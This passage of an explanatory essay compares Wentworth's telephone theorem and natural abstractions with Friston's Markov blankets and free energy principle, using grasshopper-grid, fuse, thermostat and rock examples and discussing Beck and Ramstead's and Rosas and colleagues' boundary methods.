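Here g is the probability that a hot or cold grasshopper would make those hops in that light. The outside consists of the starting cell and the light everywhere, and h is 1 if the path from that cell passes through the recorded light and 0 otherwise. The inside and outside start out independent, and the record's probability splits into a factor for each, so they stay independent once we know the record.

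For example, a grasshopper that felt sun and then hopped right has a 90% chance of being hot, and a map of the light in the rest of the grid wouldn't change that probability. The grasshopper's location is also part of the outside, and the record doesn't determine it, since the same record could come from many places.

The record has to include the grasshopper's hops. If we know only that the grasshopper felt sun and then shade, it is equally likely to be hot or cold. If a map then shows that the left landing cell was sunny and the right one was shady, the grasshopper must have hopped right, so the probability that it is hot rises to 90%.

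### What the reply leaves open

Wentworth thought the simple picture still didn't fully account for where the agent is, and said he didn't have a full answer. In the grid, "the light on the grasshopper" is a function of the cells only if some rule picks out the grasshopper in every possible state of the grid. Picking it out is easy if the grasshopper is the only green thing there. With two grasshoppers, the rule also has to keep track of which is which.

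The rule can also create dependence between cells that are otherwise independent. Suppose every cell contains an independent roll of a die, and the rule selects a cell with a higher roll than its right-hand neighbour. If the selected cell has a 2, its neighbour must have a 1, but if it has a 6, the neighbour could have anything from 1 to 5. This dependence arises because the rule conditions on a collider, the comparison between the two rolls. Pearson, who redrew the outlines of his chemical spots in every snapshot, lists this as a possible source of the dependence he found.

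Demski was more concerned about losing causal direction. His post was mainly a response to Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher. Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* defines an organism's boundary as, roughly, an approximate Markov blanket that has a direction and can change over time. Demski understood Critch to want a boundary with inputs and outputs, which a blanket without a graph doesn't automatically have. He reported that Eisenstat was "somewhat satisfied" with Wentworth's reply but thought it raised further questions of this kind.

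One reader suggested adding a second causal model, whose variables follow the agent, and a way to translate interventions between the two models. Shading the grasshopper would be a single intervention in the new model, even though it would mean shading a different grid cell each time. This could restore the distinction between inputs and outputs, but the translation would still need a rule for finding the grasshopper.

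### Labels that change

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, try to learn such a rule from data. They argue that requiring a blanket to stay on the same elements is too strict, because it excludes a flame, and too lax, because it lets any stretch of the fuse count as a thing. Allowing blankets to move makes the second problem worse, because vastly more blankets are then possible. In their view, a blanket shows only that one could divide a system in a certain way, and choosing between blankets takes an additional principle. They use Occam's razor, preferring the division that gives the simplest description of the whole system.

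Their algorithm gives each element of a system, such as a ball or a point on a fuse, one of three labels at each moment: external, boundary or internal. Three short lists of large-scale variables, s, b and z respectively, summarise what the elements with each label are doing. In the version they tested, the next value of s is a linear function of s and b plus noise, and the next value of z is a linear function of z and b plus noise. The next value of b depends on all three. An element's label determines which summary its measurements depend on, and the label can't change directly from internal to external. Each label can have several "roles", so burnt and unburnt fuse can both count as external even though they look different.

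The algorithm starts with only the measurements, so it has to infer the labels, summaries and rules together. It works out which labels are probable given its current estimate of the summaries, then re-estimates the summaries given those labels. After repeating these two steps, it updates its estimate of the rules and starts again. Different starting points can lead to different answers, so Beck and Ramstead ran the algorithm at least ten times on each system. They kept the run with the highest score on a standard measure that rewards fitting the data and penalises needless complexity.

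Maximising this score is the same as minimising a variational free energy, but the free energy belongs to the scientist's model of the system. Beck and Ramstead point out that the free energy principle describes things as minimising their own surprise, whereas a good label reduces the surprise of whoever uses it. For example, calling a particle a proton lets a physicist predict its charge and mass.

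### Four test systems

The first test was a simulated Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball swinging in at one end knocks a ball out at the other. An older method for finding fixed blankets always centred the object on the middle ball. The new algorithm most often labelled the swinging balls as the object, whichever side they were on, and the resting balls as the environment. Balls joined the boundary only briefly, during collisions, so the boundary was empty most of the time. In the next most common solution, the resting balls were the boundary, with the object on one side and the environment on the other. Beck and Ramstead note that people see the toy in both ways, so both solutions are sensible even though they identify different objects.

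For the burning fuse, the algorithm received the fuel, oxidiser and temperature at 200 points along each of 200 simulated fuses. It usually labelled the burning zone as internal, its front and back edges as the boundary, and the rest of the fuse as external. When a flame went out, the object disappeared. In some runs, the algorithm instead labelled the burnt fuse as the object and the burning zone as its boundary, but these runs scored lower. The external summary tracked the flame's position better than the internal one. This fits the grid example, where the grasshopper's location belonged to the outside.

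The third system was a Lorenz attractor, in which a single point moves chaotically around two lobes. The algorithm labelled the point internal near one lobe, external near the other and boundary in between. Because there is only one point, nothing is ever internal while something else is external. The labels therefore divide the motion into phases, which is useful, but they don't separate a thing from its surroundings.

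The last example was an artificial life simulation in which a soup of particles forms something like a cell. The algorithm could use up to 11 objects and used five: the disordered soup, a simple membrane, a more complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. When the membrane grew rotating flagella, the algorithm labeled it as a different object. Following one membrane through this change would require joining the two labels.

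Beck and Ramstead say these results settle the debate over whether the free energy principle can model objects with moving boundaries. The fuse example shows that an algorithm can find a moving flame without being told where it is, which is much of what Wentworth thought was missing. But in every model the algorithm considers, s and z interact only through b. The algorithm looks for the labels that fit best under that assumption, so it doesn't test whether the measurements at a flame's edges screen off its interior from the rest of the fuse.

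The tested version also leaves out the behaviour behind Eisenstat's objection. In the general design, label changes depend on the boundary variables, so the light on a grasshopper could affect which cell it occupies next. To make the calculations manageable, Beck and Ramstead made label changes independent of all the large-scale variables. The algorithm could still infer from the data that the grasshopper went left, but its model couldn't represent the light as the cause.

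Without new data, the labels soon become completely uncertain. The linear rules also treat any nonlinear effect as noise. Beck and Ramstead therefore warn that the algorithm "cannot be relied upon for prediction". This is a serious limitation because prediction is one of their main reasons for labelling objects. They plan to try models that switch between several linear rules.

Rorot, Korbak and colleagues (2022) argued earlier, in *Enough blanket metaphysics, time for data-driven heuristics*, that finding the blankets used in active inference requires a full formal description of the system at the outset. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm needs less, since it learns its rules from partial measurements. But someone still has to choose the elements, what to measure and the maximum number of objects.

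### Does the telephone argument need objects?

We can apply the telephone theorem without locating the grasshopper, because the blankets can be snapshots of the whole system, as with the box of gas. Each snapshot contains the grasshopper wherever it goes, and the theorem still holds when the snapshots include the surrounding air. Suppose the grasshopper belongs to one of two equally likely species. Every snapshot contains that bit of information, so it persists forever. Information about the grasshopper's early position fades. Its column after five hops shares about 0.5 bits with its column after ten, but only about 0.004 bits with its column after a thousand.

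The difficulty returns when we want a concept of a particular thing. If the grid contains one grasshopper of each species, the snapshots preserve the fact that there is one of each, but the theorem doesn't link either species to a particular animal. Wentworth says we can choose which chunks of the world to summarise so that the summaries are small. To summarise a grasshopper this way, we need a chunk that moves with it.

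The same is true of natural latents. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, the general properties of dogs are a natural latent over individual dogs, so the parts of the system are animals that move. Using fixed locations as the parts would work badly. After ten hops, the grasshopper is most likely to be in the middle column, but with a probability of only about 25%. Looking only at the cell in that column leaves about 0.75 bits of uncertainty about the species, while looking at the cell the grasshopper is in leaves none.

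Condensation doesn't avoid the problem either. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* explains that in a perfect condensation, each latent can be worked out from any one of the variables it applies to. A latent for the grasshopper's species would have to apply to all 66 combinations of cell and moment, and on any crossing 55 of them contain only air. The theory selects latents for a given set of observations, so "the cell with the grasshopper in it" would have to be one of the observations from the start.

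## What the two uses share and where they differ

Wentworth and Friston both place a Markov blanket between an inside and an outside. Wentworth asks what information about the inside is available far away, while Friston asks in what sense the inside represents the outside.

| | Wentworth's nested blankets | Friston's particular partition |
|---|---|---|
| What the blanket separates | Everything inside a cut from everything outside it | A thing's internal states from its surroundings |
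| Who chooses it | Anyone, since every cut has one | The modeller, who is looking for a thing's boundary |
| How many | An endless sequence | Usually one for each thing |
| Moment or history | A history, if the region lasts for some time | A moment in the steady-state version, a history in the path version |
| Sensing and acting | The theorem ignores the difference | The definition requires it |
| Claim about the inside | Few of its details matter far away | It looks as if it infers the outside |
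| What would count against the claim | Ordinary systems without small summaries, or minds that learn different concepts from the same world | For a given system, dependence across the blanket or a missing map; for the principle itself, nothing |

The telephone theorem holds for every sequence of nested cuts, so Wentworth's cuts don't have to follow natural boundaries. If he cut a cell down the middle, the history of the cut surface would still be a valid blanket in the sequence. Under the free energy principle, the same cut could make the left half of the cell a thing that infers the right half, so Friston needs a further reason to prefer the membrane. He and his colleagues sometimes nest blankets too, since cells make up organs and organs make up animals, but each of their blankets encloses a thing with its own internal states, while Wentworth's are only stages that information passes through.

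Critch discusses both programmes in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. He cites Wentworth's work on blankets, and argues that anyone who wants to study decisions also has to divide the blanket into an active part A and a passive part P. With V for the organism's interior and E for its environment, he measures how much information gets around the blanket in each direction:

infiltration = I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

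exfiltration = I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

If infiltration is zero, the environment affects the organism's next interior state and next action only through P. These quantities describe influences from one moment to the next, as Friston's partition does, and they allow for boundaries that leak a little. Critch built his definition from Pearl's causal graphs because he found Friston's writing "somewhat inscrutable". After finishing a second draft, he found a nearly identical diagram in a textbook Friston co-wrote.

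The last row of the table is less one-sided than it looks, because both programmes are built around mathematics that can't turn out false, and evidence bears only on the claims around it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, objects to Friston's free energy principle on these grounds in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*. He has no objection to the hypothesis that the thalamus and cortex process sensory input by approximate Bayesian inference, because that could be true or false. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* defends the principle as a mathematical tool, and notes that Ramstead and colleagues compare it to Noether's theorem, which links symmetries in physics to conserved quantities. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the principle a counterpart of the telephone theorem, not of the natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis makes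 a general prediction about physical systems and minds, while the free energy principle predicts nothing until someone applies it to a particular system.

### Conditional independence

The two uses share a definition. Ramstead considers that enough to make Pearl blankets and Friston blankets the same mathematical object, and his argument extends to Wentworth's cuts. Wentworth's use closely matches the path version of the free energy principle. Beck and Ramstead explain that once we know a boundary's whole path, we can treat it as a known force driving two otherwise separate systems. The history of the walls screens off the inside of Wentworth's closed box from the outside for the same reason.

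Conditional independence is too common to be the core of a theory about things or concepts. Speech recognisers use it when they model each sound as depending only on the current phoneme, and geneticists use it when they treat two cousins' genomes as independent given those of the grandparents they share. The only results that carry over between the programmes on this basis are those that follow from conditional independence alone, mainly the data processing inequality. This inequality limits how much information a cell's interior can contain about its surroundings, and how much a distant observer can learn about a gear. It doesn't settle whether the interior tracks anything in those surroundings, or whether a small summary of the gear can hold everything the observer could learn about it.

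### The posterior over the far side

A more specific candidate is the posterior distribution over whatever lies beyond the blanket. Neither programme seems to have published the comparison, but it takes only a few steps. Let X be the external states, B the blanket and Z the internal states. Because B screens off X from Z, they form a Markov chain, X → B → Z. If X is the source, the first two posteriors in the telephone theorem are

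f₁(B) = P(X | B) and f₂(Z) = P(X | Z)

Friston and colleagues define the belief that the interior encodes as P(X | B), which is the same distribution as f₁(B). The telephone theorem shows that this posterior converges over a sequence of further blankets. The free energy principle requires a map to this posterior from m(B), the expected internal state given the blanket.

When the interior has no noise of its own, so that Z = m(B), the map exists exactly when the interior is a link that loses no information about the source. P(X | Z) is then an average of P(X | B) over all the blanket states that produce the same interior state. This average always equals P(X | B) only if those blanket states all give the same distribution over X, which is the condition for the map to exist.

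The map can exist even if a noisy interior loses most of the information, as in the earlier Gaussian example.

Neither result implies the other. Suppose X is a fair bit, B is a copy of X that is wrong 10% of the time, and Z is an equally unreliable copy of B. The expected value of Z and the probability that X is 1 are both 0.9 when B is 1, and both 0.1 when B is 0. The map therefore exists, but the information about X still fades to nothing over a long chain of such copies. Now suppose a lamp shines either red or green light on a rock and warms it equally in both cases. Information about the colour can travel for light-years through successive blankets, but the colour doesn't affect the temperature of the rock's core. The expected interior is the same for both colours, so no map from it could recover the colour.

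The two uses therefore do share the posterior, but nothing so far explains why an interior should track it. Wentworth's explanation comes from his work on regulators and doesn't involve blankets. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem stating that the best and simplest regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth calls their paper's title and summary perhaps "the most misleading" he has seen in mathematics, because what they proved has little to do with models in the usual sense.

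*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* describes one of his replacements. Suppose a regulator sees some evidence about a system but not the system itself. If it maximises expected utility and uses no unnecessary randomness, its action must be a function of the posterior given that evidence. The regulator can still ignore most of the posterior. In a stronger version, the regulator must store a summary of its evidence before finding out which of many tasks it faces. If the tasks are varied enough, the smallest summary that lets it do as well on every task as it could with all the evidence is equivalent to the full posterior.

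On Wentworth's account, a system tracks what is outside it because it has to do a variety of tasks well, whereas under the free energy principle this tracking follows from a definition and an assumed map, regardless of how well the system does anything.

### Causal blankets

*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* points out that the posterior is also a minimal sufficient statistic. Researchers in both programmes may therefore be looking for the smallest summary that keeps all the relevant information. In *Causal blankets*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) construct boundaries directly from such summaries.

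They start with a system that someone has already divided into an agent and an environment and measured at regular intervals. Take two possible histories of the agent. If both lead to the same predictions of the environment's next state, whatever the environment's own history, put them in the same group. The group that the agent's actual history belongs to is its active state, A. This is the smallest summary of the agent's past that satisfies

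I(agent's past ; environment's next state | A, environment's past) = 0

In the same way, grouping the environment's histories by their effect on the agent gives the sensory state, S. Together, S and A form the causal blanket. Rosas and colleagues prove that every such division has a causal blanket, and that it is unique apart from relabelling.

For example, suppose a thermostat turns a heater on when the room is below 19°C and off when it is above 21°C, and otherwise leaves the heater as it is. It also counts the hours the heater has run. The thermostat affects the room only through the heater, so A has two values, on and off. The room affects the thermostat only by being too cold, too warm or in between, so S has three values.

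The causal blanket construction drops several of Friston's conditions. The system doesn't need a steady state, and its next state can depend on its whole past. The split into sensing and acting is derived from the data because each half has to predict the other's future, whereas a blanket at a single moment is symmetric. If a system has Friston's four groups of states, and every influence he permits is present, the causal blanket in discrete time consists of his sensory and active states.

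Rosas and colleagues also raise an objection about memory. If the blanket condition holds at a single moment, the interior can't share more information with the outside than it shares with the blanket. The thermostat's counter can break this rule, because a high count is evidence of cold weather even to someone who knows the room's present temperature and whether the heater is on. Similarly, a sleeping squirrel may remember where it buried its nuts, though its skin and muscles need not contain information about the place. The history of the causal blanket accounts for the counter, because anyone who knows when the heater was on can work out the count.

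That history screens off the agent from the environment, as a Pearl blanket does, if their next states are independent given everything that happened before. Otherwise, some dependence remains outside the blanket. Rosas and colleagues measure how far the system is from two halves that evolve separately, and split the total into the information that passes through A, the information that passes through S, and this remainder. The remainder may only mean that measurements were too infrequent, or it may mean that the two halves work so closely together that describing them as an agent and an environment is misleading. Every division of a system has a causal blanket, even one that cuts a cell in half, so a measure like this is useful for comparing divisions. But the theory doesn't yet include an account of inference.

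Rosas and colleagues don't discuss nested blankets, but the telephone theorem can apply to their causal blankets when the regions are nested. Suppose that each patch of space directly affects only itself and its neighbours, that the remainder is zero, and that the nested regions are well spaced. Then the causal blankets of the regions smaller than the nth depend only on what happens inside the nth region, and those of the larger regions depend only on what happens outside it. The history of the nth blanket screens off the inside from the outside, so the histories of the successive blankets form a Markov chain.

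The two programmes share a method for discarding irrelevant detail, but their summaries are meant to predict different things. *Sufficient Statistics* defines a summary as predictively sufficient if it predicts future observations as well as the whole past would. A causal blanket is sufficient for predicting the next moment, so a rock's blanket has to include every vibration of its surface that will nudge a molecule of air. Wentworth wants a summary that is sufficient for predicting things much further away, where noise has drowned out the vibrations.

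### A rock and a thermostat

A rock is close to an ideal natural abstraction. On AXRP, Wentworth makes the point with a water bottle, which contains an enormous number of particles but whose position and orientation take only six numbers to describe. Similarly, if you know a rock's shape, you can work out from almost any patch of it where the other patches are. A distant observer can use the rock's position and orientation and ignore the rest. This makes the rock easy to reason about, but has no bearing on whether it thinks.

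Under the free energy principle, the rock can also have beliefs, in a thin sense. Suppose the rock is in a small closed box, where it and the air affect each other's temperature equally. We can reuse the Gaussian example for the temperatures of the air, surface and core, reversing the sign of the surface variable so that all three rise together. For any surface temperature, the expected core temperature equals the expected air temperature, so by definition the core encodes a correct belief about the air. A speaker on the podcast episode *The Physics of Survival* accepts this kind of conclusion, saying the principle explains why everything that exists looks as if it tracks what is outside it. The speaker calls this relation "weak" and says it needn't involve mental images.

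The simple thermostat does worse. Suppose its temperature sensor and heater are the blanket and its switch is the interior. When the heater is on, the switch is on whether the room is at 19.5°C or 20.5°C. The same expected interior goes with different expected temperatures, so the map doesn't exist. It would exist for a thermostat with a needle that follows the temperature, and it might exist for this one if we counted the sensor as part of the interior.

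It is odd for a test of inference to favour the rock over the thermostat, since only the thermostat acts to control the temperature. Defenders of the principle can reply that the active states are what matter, and some of Friston's collaborators have shown that active inference includes PID control, a standard method for keeping a quantity near a target. The active states do seem the right place to look for the difference, but that means having a blanket and a map isn't what makes something an agent.

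Wentworth has a way to describe the difference too. In his post *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, optimising a system means making its state cheap to describe in a particular code. Suppose u(x) measures how desirable a state x is, and the code is the best one for a distribution P(x) proportional to 2^u(x). Describing x then takes

−log₂ P(x) = constant − u(x)

bits, so the shortest average description goes with the highest expected utility. If the code gives short descriptions to rooms near 20°C, the thermostat shortens the description of its room. Putting a rock there instead wouldn't do much.

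The thermostat also illustrates Wentworth's argument on AXRP that agents, which he thinks of as systems that optimise things at a distance, can do so only through the information that travels. A heater in one corner can't arrange the molecules on the other side of the room, but it can raise their temperature. The thermostat's sensory state is therefore a function of temperature, a natural abstraction, though it takes only three values. A greenhouse thermostat set to 12°C would divide the same temperatures differently. So two devices can depend on the same abstraction but have different categories, which shows on a small scale that available information doesn't guarantee shared concepts.

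### A common theory or a common term?

The best case for a common theory starts with what the researchers want to explain. On AXRP, Wentworth says he started with bacteria such as *E. coli*, which swim towards sugar by checking whether its concentration has been rising. Biologists describe them as gathering information and making decisions, but model them with equations for an ordinary dynamical system. Wentworth wants to derive the bacterium's model of the world from those equations, and Friston's programme offers a way to do that.

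Beck and Ramstead classify objects by the statistics of their boundaries, so two objects with different insides are of the same type if their boundaries behave the same way in the same environment. Like Wentworth, they discard internal details that make no difference elsewhere, but they keep everything that reaches the boundary, while Wentworth keeps only information that travels far.

The two programmes share a formula. Active inference chooses actions by their expected free energy, which has one term for gaining information and another for reaching preferred observations. One of Wentworth's readers pointed out that the second term is the average description length from his post. Someone could try to combine the programmes by using the telephone theorem to work out what information reaches an organism, the regulator theorem to explain why the organism keeps track of it, and active inference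 to model how. Critch finds the similarities "encouraging" and thinks people are converging on related ideas, but he rejects the claim that organisms minimise free energy. He argues that many organisms settle for outcomes that are good enough, and that they persist because they keep themselves working as decision-makers, not because they avoid surprise.

However, most of these overlaps don't depend on blankets. The shared formula contains none, and the regulator theorem would hold without them. Demski endorses the critique by Bruineberg and colleagues and then calls other theories of agents' boundaries "unrelated" to Friston's. He once thought active inference made the same mistake about moving things as those theories, but he has since withdrawn the argument behind that objection. Bruineberg and colleagues' objection to Friston blankets would also apply to anyone who borrowed the free energy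 principle's conclusions for Wentworth's cuts.

Wentworth doesn't seem to have compared the telephone theorem with the free energy principle. He told Filan that he hadn't spent much time on neuroscience, though he thought people could reach similar intuitions there. He views agents' boundaries as Markov blankets, but this doesn't settle whether they are Markov blankets in Friston's sense.

Evidence for one use doesn't support the other, which strengthens the case that they share only a term. Showing that a cell tracks its surroundings wouldn't show that gears and trees have small summaries, and finding the same concepts in many neural networks wouldn't establish a particular partition for any of them. But limits on one use do apply to the other. Virgo and colleagues' point that the blanket usually has to be a history applies to any boundary Wentworth draws around an agent. The telephone theorem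 also restricts what an organism can infer, since anything its interior encodes about distant events must have passed through every blanket in between.
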